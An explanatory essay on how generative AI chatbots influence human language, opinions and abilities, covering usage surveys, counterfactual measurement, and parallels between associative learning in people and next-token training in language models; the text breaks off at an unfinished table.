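# Generative AI as an influence on human thinking, and what it means for cognition and autonomy

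## What it means for AI to influence thinking

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers questions in ordinary language. Each chatbot runs on a language model, which is a type of neural network (a very large adjustable mathematical function). A company trains the model to predict the next piece of text, then usually trains it further to answer people helpfully. People ask chatbots to draft letters, look things up and advise on decisions, so part of what they read now comes from these models.

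People have always taken words and opinions from parents, friends, teachers, books and broadcasters. The modest claim about AI is that its output is now one more influence on what people say, consider, believe and can do. *Role Reversals*, an article on AI and human behaviour in Communications of the ACM, makes the bolder claim that algorithms "systematically reshape words, thoughts, and actions". The modest claim could be true even if the bolder one is badly exaggerated, because a real influence can still be tiny or short-lived.

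### Influence as a difference

AI influence is a difference in what a person says, considers, believes or can do that would not exist without exposure to AI output. This definition is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, a chatbot's influence on a person's opinion is the difference between Y₁, the opinion they hold after reading its answer, and Y₀, the opinion they would have held at the same moment without reading it. Most of the difficulty in measuring influence arises because nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀, since the person either read the answer or did not.

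Agreement with a chatbot is therefore not enough to show influence. Someone who already favoured a policy before reading an answer that supports it may have Y₁ equal to Y₀. An answer can also influence someone without visibly changing their view, as when a person about to change their mind reads a reassuring answer and keeps their original view. The person need not notice the influence, and it can be harmless, as when a chatbot corrects a wrong date.

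The phrase "without exposure" is awkward because a person with no chatbot might have stared at a blank page, searched the web or asked a colleague. The chatbot's influence may be large compared with the blank page, but nil compared with a web search that would have turned up the same facts. Both answers are right, so a figure for influence means little unless the reader knows which comparison was used. Oddly, the definition also implies that if someone takes an idea from a chatbot but would have met it in a newspaper an hour later, the influence is zero after that hour, even though the idea came from the chatbot. That seems correct for measuring effects, but it may not be for deciding whose idea it is.

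Editing offers an unusually good stand-in for Y₀. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay came with a first draft, an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three large language models (LLMs) and compared each model's revision with the one the student had made without AI. This is a clean comparison of texts, but it can't show any effect on the students' opinions, because no student read the models' versions.

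### Five things that can change

Suppose a parent uses a chatbot to write to a school about a proposed phone ban. The chatbot may change only the wording, for example by writing "this underscores the importance of" where the parent meant "this matters".

It may also change which ideas the parent considers. Perhaps the parent had thought about lessons and bullying, and the chatbot brought up children who use a phone to monitor their diabetes. The parent may reject this point and still have been influenced, because they would not otherwise have thought of it.

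An attitude is a lasting view for or against something. The parent might, for example, come to favour bans in general more. A judgement is a conclusion about a particular question, often one with a right answer, such as whether a study the school quotes really shows better exam results. If the parent asks the chatbot that question and accepts its reply, the chatbot has changed a judgement, possibly without changing the parent's attitude.

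Lasting ability is the hardest of the five to see. Only a test without the chatbot can show whether, after a year of such letters, the parent can still write one or read a study alone as well as before.

These effects can move in opposite directions. An accurate chatbot could improve someone's judgement on every question they asked it while their ability to judge unaided declined. *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2025), a review mainly about students and other novices, describes a beginner programmer who looks for help on the web. The beginner has to skim several sources, understand each, apply it to the problem and compare possible solutions. With a language model, the same beginner can skip much of this and still end up with working code, which may be excellent, but they lose the practice. The review sorts effects by mental process, such as reasoning,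 creativity and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking). That suits teachers, but one altered paragraph can fall under several of these headings at once, and a change in wording or in a verdict is easier to measure than a change in "reasoning".

### People who never open a chatbot

Generative AI influences its users directly, and it indirectly influences the people who read what users write or talk with them. For example, a head teacher who receives a letter that a parent wrote with AI may repeat a phrase or an argument from it at a staff meeting, where nobody knows that it came from AI.

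AI can influence researchers through academic peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis according to which AI generated or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. A researcher who rewrites a paper to satisfy such a review is affected by AI without having used it. AI's influence can also spread through conversation. Levin Brinkmann, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, told Communications of the ACM that people unconsciously imitate those around them, so a word can pass from chatbot to user and from user to friend. Text that people write with AI can also end up in the training data of later models, creating a feedback loop.

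Chatbots indirectly influence even people who do not use them. If this influence moves non-users in the same direction as users, comparing the two groups will underestimate the total effect.

### Why different people get similar answers

Developers start building a language model by collecting a large amount of text, including books, articles, websites and song lyrics. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "she poured the tea into the", for example, "cup" should get a high probability and "because" almost none. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable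 next time. It repeats this across trillions of tokens.

The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, then have people compare different answers to the same request. A second model typically learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well on those predictions. Companies now also use ratings from other AI systems and train the model on tasks where a program can check the result. When a user types a question, the finished model generates its answer one token at a time, choosing each token according to the probabilities it has computed, usually with a little randomness.

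Two strangers who ask a model the same question are likely to get similar answers, because the same parameters set the probabilities for both. Training on human ratings narrows the range further. If most raters like a balanced answer with a short list, such answers become more probable for every user, including those who would have rated them badly. Switching to another company's model may not add much variety, because developers train on overlapping text with similar methods. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier research in which models from different providers gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts.

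A chatbot's answers to a question vary with the user's wording, anything it has stored from earlier conversations, and random sampling. But if a million people ask the same model, even a slight lean shared by its answers pushes them all the same way. If they each asked a different friend instead, the friends' leanings would partly cancel out across the population.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

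ChatGPT, the largest generative AI service, had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. In autumn 2026, Adam Fry of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). These sources may define a user differently, so the growth between their counts is approximate. Users also sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

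Good surveys of the United States disagree about how many people use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that about half use chatbots. Good Morning America reported the exact share as 49%, up from 33% in 2024, with 24% using them daily. Pew changed the wording of its question in between, so the size of the rise is approximate. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Only 13% get news from them, and one in ten turns to them for emotional support. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a survey from Elon University, found in May that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain a gap of sixteen points. The questions differed, and probably the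 samples did too, so the most precise estimate possible is somewhere between half and two-thirds of adults.

More Americans encounter AI text in search results, where a generated summary often appears above the links. Six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read these summaries, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by December, 77% were coming across them at least sometimes. This exposure is direct, but hardly anyone chose it the way people choose to open a chatbot.

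As for what people ask, the fullest record is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from individual ChatGPT accounts. A language model, not a person, sorts a sample of one million messages a month by topic. The sample leaves out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so it understates use at work. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files, and the main changes are these:

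| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about another fifth of messages seek information. Writing's share of messages has fallen because other uses have grown faster, but people almost certainly write with ChatGPT more than they did. The number of writing requests would have fallen only if total traffic had grown by less than about 60% since July 2024, and the number of users alone seems to have grown by more than that since mid-2025.

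Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Such requests have more to do with what people consider and decide than with how they phrase it. Even at work, Americans use ChatGPT most for making decisions, which accounts for 21.6% of work requests (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Politics is a partial exception, since only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). This limits how many people chatbots could have directly influenced in that campaign.

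### What different kinds of evidence can show

Usage figures establish exposure. To get from exposure to influence, researchers need some substitute for the missing Y₀.

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign access to the AI at random. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, so the difference between their average results estimates the average effect of access. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 45 without AI and 55 with a chatbot they could use as they liked. People with the chatbot chose how much to use it, and 28 of the 55 had it generate less than 40% of their text, or none. Comparing all 55 with the other 45 is a proper randomized comparison, but comparing heavy users with everyone else is weaker, because people who hand over most of an essay may have cared less about the question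 to begin with. Most experiments are also short, and a change that appears in one sitting may not last a week.

A natural experiment relies on an event that changed people's exposure without any researcher arranging it. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the obvious candidate. One research team gathered 740,000 hours of talk from YouTube and other audio sources, recorded before and after that date, according to Communications of the ACM. Such data capture real speech over years and reflect both direct and indirect influence. But much else changed in those years, so attributing a shift in speech to ChatGPT requires a good comparison, for example between words that chatbots favour and words that they do not but that had followed the same trend until 2022. Recordings also rarely reveal whether the speaker had ever used a chatbot.

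Surveys are the best way to find out who uses AI and what for, but they are poor at measuring how it affects people. Gottfried and colleagues asked people whether chatbots help or hurt their creativity, and Rainie and Anderson asked users whether they were growing too dependent on chatbots. To answer accurately, respondents would have to know how creative or self-reliant they would be now if they had never used a chatbot, which they cannot observe. A person whose vocabulary or opinions had shifted unnoticed would report no effect. The answers are still good evidence of how people regard their own use.

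## How people and language models learn associations

A chatbot's answer can change what someone says next month only if it leaves a trace in their mind. One simple kind of trace is an association, a learned link through which one idea or word tends to bring up another without reasoning, as "salt" brings up "pepper" for many English speakers. Language models also learn which words go together, and the rule that adjusts them closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule, published in 1972 to explain how animals learn to expect food or a shock. This similarity covers only part of how models learn, and a smaller part of how people learn.

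### From Hume to Pavlov

John Locke coined the phrase "association of ideas" in 1700. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, Locke meant links that come from chance or habit, and saw them as a failure to reason properly. A few decades later, David Hume used association more broadly, to explain the ordinary train of thought. He held that ideas are copies of earlier sense impressions, and that one idea leads to another through resemblance, contiguity (nearness in time or place), or cause and effect. For example, a portrait makes us think of the sitter, one room of a house makes us think of the next, and thinking of a wound makes us think of pain.

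David Hartley, writing in 1749, thought that contiguity, meaning two things occurring close together, was enough by itself to form an association. Most later theories gave contiguity the main role. In the simplest version, an association grows stronger each time the two things occur together.

Ivan Pavlov found a way to measure association. Dogs salivate at the smell of meat powder without training. Pavlov repeatedly paired the powder with a neutral cue (a bell, in the best-known version) until the cue alone made the dogs salivate. Psychologists call this classical conditioning.

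Pairing a cue with an outcome does not always strengthen the association between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes two experiments from the late 1960s that showed this. Leon Kamin first taught rats that a light predicts a shock, then presented the light and a noise together before each shock. The rats did not learn to expect a shock from the noise alone, because the light already predicted it. This effect is called blocking. Robert Rescorla always paired a tone with a shock, but also gave the rats shocks without the tone. The rats learned to associate the shocks with the room, not the tone.

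### Learning from prediction error

Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained both results in 1972 by proposing that animals learn from prediction error, the gap between what they expected and what occurred. Their rule is

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the link from one cue to the outcome, and ΔV is its change on one trial. The number α stands for how noticeable the cue is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The greatest strength the outcome can support is λ, which is 0 if the outcome does not occur. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present and represents what the animal currently expects. The strengths of absent cues do not change.

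Suppose that α is 1 for both cues, λ is 1, and β is 0.2, the value that Rescorla and Wagner originally used when the outcome occurs. A rat gets twenty trials with the light alone, and then the noise joins the light:

| Trial | Expected (ΣV) | Error (λ − ΣV) | Change for each cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2, light | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 3, light | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 |
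| 20, light | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 21, light and noise | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

From trial 21 the two cues share the small remaining error, so the strength of the noise's link never rises much above 0.006. If the rat had experienced the light and noise together from the start, the strength of each link would have approached 0.5. The rule explains Rescorla's experiment in the same way, because the room is also a cue. Shocks without the tone strengthen the room's link, which leaves less error to strengthen the tone's.

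The rule also weakens links. If the shocks stop, λ is 0, the error is negative, and the light loses associative strength on every trial. The rule fits animals less well here, because a response that has faded in this way often returns after a delay, which suggests that the original link survived and something else was suppressing it. The activity of dopamine neurons gives some support to prediction error, since it closely matches the errors in a later extension of the rule, but researchers still dispute what that activity means.

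If people learn from chatbot text in this way, reading words paired as they already expect should barely change their associations, however often they read them. The amount of chatbot text people read would then, by itself, be a poor predictor of how much it influences them.

### How a language model learns the next token

To get its next-token probabilities, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. When the real next token arrives, the outcome y is 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. Training then moves each score in proportion to the difference between outcome and prediction:

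Change in score = η(y − p)

Here p is the probability the model gave the token and η is the learning rate. This follows because training is designed to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that the slope of that quantity with respect to a token's score is p − y, and training moves the score down the slope.

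Take "she poured the tea into the" again, pretend that only four tokens exist, and let η be 0.1. The text continues with "mug":

| Token | p before | y | y − p | Change in score | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.30 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.070 | 0.324 |
| cup | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.050 | 0.479 |
| sink | 0.19 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.019 | 0.188 |
| because | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.001 | 0.010 |

Each wrong token's score falls in proportion to the probability the model gave it, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) also notes. The score for "cup" therefore falls most, while the score for "because" hardly falls, since the model gave it almost no probability. If "mug" follows this phrase 30% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.30, the rises and falls in its score cancel out on average (0.3 × 0.70 = 0.7 × 0.30), so its probability stays near the true frequency.

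### Where the two rules match

The table treats the scores as if the training program could change them directly. In fact it changes the parameters that produce them. In the simplest model, with one layer, each word in the context is a cue, x, with the value 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. A candidate's score is the sum of the weights from the words present. The weight w from a word to a candidate then changes by

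Δw = η(y − p)x

This has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The learning rate η replaces αβ, the outcome y replaces λ, the prediction p replaces ΣV, and x restricts learning to cues that are present. It also produces blocking. If "tea" already makes "cup" 99% probable, the error is only 0.01 when "saucer" is added to the context, so the link from "saucer" to "cup" barely grows.

In 1960, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published an error-correcting rule that later became a building block of neural networks. According to *Keeping it simple* (2020), the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner rediscovered it by accident. In *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022) compare the two rules and treat the psychologists' version as the engineers' rule with extra parameters.

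The equations still differ. Rescorla and Wagner's prediction is a plain sum, so an animal's expectation of food can rise without lowering its expectation of a shock. Softmax makes the probabilities of all the candidate words add up to one, so raising the probability of "mug" lowers the combined probability of the others.

### What changes in a deep network

The final layer of a full language model still follows this pattern. A simplified analysis in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) gives the change in that layer's weights as the prediction error multiplied by the features the layer receives. Earlier layers compute these features, which are no longer fixed words. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error to adjust those earlier layers too, so the features also change as the model learns.

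Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, makes how much one token contributes depend on the others. "Bank" can therefore be a cue for "loan" in one sentence and for "river" in another, which a single V for each pair of words can't represent.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for a transformer's weights early in training. The formulas depend on three statistics of the text: how often one token directly follows another, as "flew" follows "bird"; how interchangeable two tokens are, like "car" and "truck"; and how often one token appears anywhere before another in the context, which can link a country with its capital. In the formulas, links between neighbouring tokens grow first and the attention weights later. The proof applies only to early training in a network made of attention layers alone, but the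 weights of a network they trained on natural text stayed close to the formulas beyond this early stage.

The three statistics loosely match Hume's principles of association, with contiguity at two distances and a kind of resemblance. This resemblance is between the uses of words rather than between things, and the model builds it from contiguity. "Car" and "truck" count as alike because similar words come before them. James Mill proposed the same reduction for the human mind in 1829, arguing that we link similar things because we usually see them together, like sheep in a flock. His son John Stuart Mill thought this was perhaps the least successful simplification in his father's book. It works better for language models, which have only text to learn from. None of the three statistics separately measures cause and effect, though models can learn from the many causal statements in text.

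### Associations within a conversation

Companies normally keep a chatbot's parameters fixed while people use it, but it can still pick up a new pattern from the conversation. Given "strawberry: red, banana: yellow, plum:", a model will usually continue with a colour. This is called in-context learning, and it changes only the model's internal activity.

*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) compared in-context learning, which uses examples in the input, with learning through parameter changes. The researchers had small networks sort items into two categories. Networks that could learn only by changing parameters did better when the examples were shuffled, because a long run of one category made them forget the other. Networks that could also learn in context did better when each category's examples came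 together, provided a simple rule separated the categories. People show both patterns. Part of this match came from the researchers' training, which had given the networks practice on rule-based tasks with examples grouped the same way. However, ordinary pretrained language models also did better with grouped examples on a related task.

A network that solves a task in context makes few errors, so training hardly changes its parameters. Similarly, people who hold a rule in working memory learn it faster but retain it less well.

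Whether in-context learning follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule depends on the type of attention. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) proves that DeltaNet, an alternative to standard softmax attention, follows the rule exactly. DeltaNet compares each new item with what it has already stored for that cue and stores only the difference. On a scale where 1 is complete blocking, it scored 0.94 in a calculation with idealised cues, but only about 0.08 in a small trained network. Softmax attention has no exact counterpart among the classical learning rules and showed no blocking in the idealised test. A standard model's final layer can therefore be trained by a rule very like Rescorla–Wagner, while the model links items within a conversation quite differently. Qiao's trained networks had at most two layers, so large models might behave differently.

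### Do pairs become more alike or more distinct?

Learning that two things go together can also change how a brain or a model represents each of them. One theory of human memory predicts that the representations of paired items become more alike, and another predicts that they become more distinct, which helps prevent confusion between the items. The non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis predicts that representations of moderately similar items become more distinct, while those of very similar or very dissimilar items stay the same or become more alike. A 2022 brain-imaging study found that representations of moderately similar pictures became more distinct in one part of the hippocampus, a region central to memory.

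In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) adapted that study to six open models with roughly one to nine billion parameters. They repeated a pair of tokens in the context, then gave the first token and checked whether the model predicted the second. For each model, they chose 12 pairs at each of 17 levels of initial similarity, from 0.1 to 0.95, where 1 means that the model's internal representations of the two tokens point in the same direction. They then measured how the similarity changed with repetition.

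The models needed three to eight repetitions to approach their best accuracy of 90–100%. While accuracy was still rising, dissimilar pairs became more similar. Once accuracy was stable, pairs with a starting similarity of about 0.55 to 0.75 became significantly more distinct. Dissimilar pairs were still more similar than at the start, and very similar pairs changed little. This is the U-shaped curve the hypothesis predicts. Pairs moved apart more when the second token had many close competitors in the vocabulary, which suggests competition from existing knowledge plays a part.

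This result is interesting but fragile. It comes from the last layer, and when Kolling and colleagues chose pairs to suit the middle layers, the most similar pairs moved apart most. Most of the tokens were word fragments or bits of computer code. With real words, two of the models showed mostly a steady decline instead of the U-shape. Some pairs also matched a token with itself, such as "testing" with "testing" and "century" with "century" in Mistral's moderate range. Such pairs are an odd way to test whether a model learns a new association. Because the parameters never changed, the experiment can't show that models store lasting memories as people do.

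### Where people and models differ

The most obvious difference is that language models learn from far more data than people do. Pre-training covers trillions of tokens, and someone who heard 30,000 words a day would need about 90,000 years to hear one trillion. Children still learn about 6,000 words by age six.

People can also learn from a single example. In one experiment, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett asked children for "the chromium tray, not the red one", using "chromium" to mean olive green. All the children handed over the right tray, and more than half still remembered the word when tested later. Charles Gallistel and colleagues reanalysed experiments on animals and argued that individual animals also tend to learn in sudden steps, and that their learning looks gradual only when researchers average over a group.

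The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* treats difficulty with one-shot learning, or learning from a single example, as a serious weakness of backpropagation. That is fair for changes to a model's parameters, but a current chatbot can use a made-up word correctly after one definition in the conversation. Chatbots still have trouble retaining what they learn this way. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), a set of tests for learning without explicit reminders, starts from the premise that current models cannot form lasting associations from feedback. Some chatbots save notes between conversations, but rereading a note is more like looking something up than having learned it.

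People and animals also learn associations through their bodies. A rat in Kamin's experiment feels the shock, and a child who learns "hot" may have touched a stove. A model trained on text has only what people wrote about such experiences. Models trained on images or sound have more to learn from, but they still have no body that can feel sick.

Evolution has also prepared animals to learn some links more easily than others. John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water accompanied by a light and a sound, then made them sick with radiation. The rats came to avoid the flavour, but not the light and sound. Rats given shocks instead linked them with the light and sound, but not the flavour. In related work, rats learned to avoid a taste even when the sickness came up to 12 hours later. This taste aversion is called the Garcia effect. People show something similar after food poisoning,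 and knowing that the food they avoid was not to blame does little to remove the disgust.

The Garcia effect is a problem for the Rescorla–Wagner rule as well as for contiguity. The rule gives each cue one α, but taste would need a higher α than light when the outcome is sickness and a lower one when it is a shock. A language model's parameters start as random numbers, so it has no built-in tendency to link taste with sickness. It has to learn from text that food can make people ill and that lights generally don't.

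What people and animals learn depends partly on what they want. Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes that they could open by moving a lever, and concluded that animals repeat actions that bring satisfaction and drop those that bring discomfort. Hunger, fear and curiosity affect what a person notices and which outcomes matter to them. In pre-training, nothing matters to the model in this sense, and an error in predicting a recipe counts as much as an error in predicting a suicide note. Later training with human ratings is closer to what Thorndike described, because it makes highly rated answers more likely. But the rating is only a number in a calculation, which works whether or not the model feels any satisfaction.

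### Is error correction still association?

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that the Rescorla–Wagner rule belongs to associationism. Associationism originally appealed to people because of its simple claim that the mind links things that experience pairs. Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Gallistel argue that a learner who compares predictions with outcomes is doing more than this, so a theory that adds the comparison is associationist only in name. Defenders, including Rescorla, see the rule as a refinement of associationism, since the links still come from experience and still work without reasoning.

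Hoppe and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that error-driven learning is discriminative, meaning that the learner discovers which cues distinguish one outcome from another. A cue gains strength when the outcome it predicts occurs and loses strength when that outcome fails to occur, and all the cues present compete for a limited total strength. In their view, learning itself determines which features matter, so the learner does not start with ready-made elements and combine them.

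Much of this dispute is about the word "association". If an association is a learned link by which one idea activates another without reasoning, then a link formed by error correction counts, whether in a rat or a one-layer model, because the definition doesn't specify how the link forms. Whether thinking itself is associative is a separate question. But Hoppe and colleagues are right that the strength of a link depends on what else was present and what the learner already expected, which the footpath picture leaves out. Counting how often a chatbot has put two words together is therefore not enough to work out how strongly a reader connects them.

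## How far human ideas and model outputs arise in the same way

People use learned associations to think. In idea formation, a person retrieves material from memory, combines some of it and selects a result. A chatbot asked for ideas also starts from a cue and produces something that was not in the question. People and models seem to retrieve material in partly similar ways. Whether models also reason is much more disputed, but the answer matters less to how AI influences people than one might expect.

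### From a cue to a finished thought

Suppose someone asks Ana for an unusual use for a rubber boot. According to Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 theory of spreading activation, the word "boot" activates the concept BOOT in her semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. Activation then spreads to associated concepts such as FOOT, RAIN and MUD, and from those to their neighbours. Activation decays over time, as *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) explains, so distant concepts usually receive little of it.

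Much of the evidence comes from priming, in which one word makes a related word easier to recognise. In a typical experiment, people see a string of letters and say as fast as they can whether it is a word. If someone who has just read "mouse" recognises "cursor" faster than "toaster", then MOUSE had probably activated CURSOR a little. Links can also be stronger in one direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who associates TOUCAN only with GREEN, but GREEN with grass, tea, Kermit and much else. TOUCAN should bring GREEN to mind faster than GREEN brings TOUCAN, because activation from GREEN spreads over many more links.

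Researchers cannot observe these links directly, so they estimate them from what people say. For example, they ask a group of people to name as many animals as possible in a minute, then connect the animals that tend to appear in the same lists. The result is a semantic network, with words as points and associations as lines between them.

In 1962, the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed an associative theory of creativity, in which creative thinking combines mental elements into something new and useful, and the result is more creative when the elements start further apart. People with a few dominant associations should therefore find it harder to be original than people with many associations of similar strength. For example, someone who strongly associates BOOT with FOOT will keep thinking about footwear, while someone with more even associations might go from RAIN to WATERPROOF, then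 to BUCKET and FLOWERPOT.

Mednick's Remote Associates Test gives people three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) point out that critics find this an odd way to measure creativity because each question has one correct answer.

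Ana now has a boot and a flowerpot in mind, but she still has to work out whether the boot could serve as a flowerpot. A boot holds soil, but it also holds water, and roots rot in standing water. She concludes that an old boot would make a good flowerpot if she drilled holes in the sole. Links between BOOT, FLOWERPOT and HOLE could have brought each part of this thought to mind, but they don't include the fact that the holes are for draining water.

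### What association leaves out

Someone who associates GREEN with TOUCAN tends to think of one after the other. This association can mislead them, but it can't be false, because it isn't a claim about the world. They make a claim, which may be wrong, only when they judge that a toucan is green and so attribute a colour to a bird. Philosophers call attributing a property to something predication, and explaining how associations alone could produce it is an old problem for associationism.

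The order of concepts in a thought matters too. "Audrey wronged Max" and "Max wronged Audrey" involve the same three concepts but mean different things. Inference also relies on structure. If every pot without holes rots roots, and this boot has no holes, then the boot will rot roots if Ana uses it as a pot. The conclusion would still follow if she replaced pots and roots with things she had never thought of together. In the encyclopedia's example, by contrast, someone's thoughts jump from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho" simply because they associate Idaho with the cold.

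People's reactions can also change faster than repeated pairing would predict. In one set of experiments, participants read about a man who broke into a building and appeared to ransack it. When they learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire, their opinion of him immediately turned from negative to positive, even on tests meant to measure automatic reactions. But disgust after food poisoning barely responds to reasons. People have both kinds of reaction, and psychologists disagree about how much of ordinary thought each explains.

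In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not account for structured thought unless they merely implemented a symbol-manipulating system. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) reviews evidence that weakens this argument. In one study, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a stream of small artificial tasks, each with its own rules for turning instructions into outputs. It learned to combine new instructions about as accurately as people and made similar mistakes. Other researchers looked inside trained networks and found a mechanism for variable binding, which keeps a role, such as "the one who did the wronging", separate from whoever fills it. The separation is only partial, so Millière thinks these networks process real structure, but in a way that classical theories of symbols don't describe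 well.

The fact that a system consists of weighted connections also doesn't show that it can't reason. Most defenders of symbolic thought believe that the brain is such a network and runs something like a symbolic program.

### Comparing people's and models' associations

In a free association test, people read a cue word and say the first word that comes to mind. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, took the first answers that about 100 people had given to each of 490 English cues. They then gave every cue 100 times to each of three open models, all of them now old:

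| | Different answers per cue, on average | Different answers to "beach" | Answered "sand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 30 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 17 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 4 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.4 | 1 | 100% |

Both people and models tended to answer rare words with more common ones, and abstract words with more concrete ones. Qwen gave the same answer to a cue nearly every time, usually one that many people had given. The researchers also raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often. At the highest temperature, Mistral gave 33.8 different answers per cue, close to the human figure, but its answers were much less typical of people.

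This comparison is a little unfair, because a hundred people have a hundred different memories. Giving one model the same cue a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times, and that person might unsurprisingly keep saying "sand". The table is good evidence that a model doesn't resemble a crowd, but it doesn't show whether a model retrieves words differently from an individual.

People's and models' answers also differ in content. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, tested 40 emotional Slovene words on three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is also old now. The models' answers overlapped with people's by 14–23%, while people's answers typically overlap by no more than 40%. For negative words, the models' answers were more negative than people's, averaging 0.25–0.29 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), compared with 0.37 for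 people. One reason may be that people often answer with an opposite, which the models almost never did. People also gave answers that came from jokes, films and private memories, such as "no diaper" for "truth". Forty words is a small sample, but *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that people's associations covered a wider range of words. People's associations also predicted separate ratings of words' concreteness and emotional meaning better than models' associations did.

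People and models resemble each other more closely when they search memory for a list of items. People asked to name animals typically give several from one category, such as pets, then switch to another, such as sea animals, after a longer pause. Some psychologists compare this to foraging, in which an animal leaves a patch as the food there runs out. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, looked for the same pattern inside five open models with two to nine billion parameters. In four of them, they could estimate the 25 concepts that a layer most strongly inclined the model to say. The model was more likely to switch categories when these concepts included fewer unnamed animals from the current category.

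Leckie and colleagues then found a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted switching. Pushing Gemma 2 9B's activity along this direction raised its switching rate from 29% to 70%, and pushing it the other way cut the rate to 7%. This is much better evidence of a shared search strategy than similar lists would be, since a model could learn to write such lists by copying human ones. But two systems can both forage through different mechanisms, and Leckie and colleagues leave open how similar the underlying processes are.

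### Does a similar network produce similar ideas?

Mednick's theory suggests that original people should have well-connected semantic networks, with short paths between distant words. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, tested whether the same is true of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. They asked 81 psychology students, and GPT-4o in 81 separate chats, for original uses for a shoe and a fork. Two experts rated the originality of the ideas without knowing where they came from. The researchers split the students into a more original and a less original half, and estimated the semantic networks from other word tasks:

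| | Less original students | More original students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
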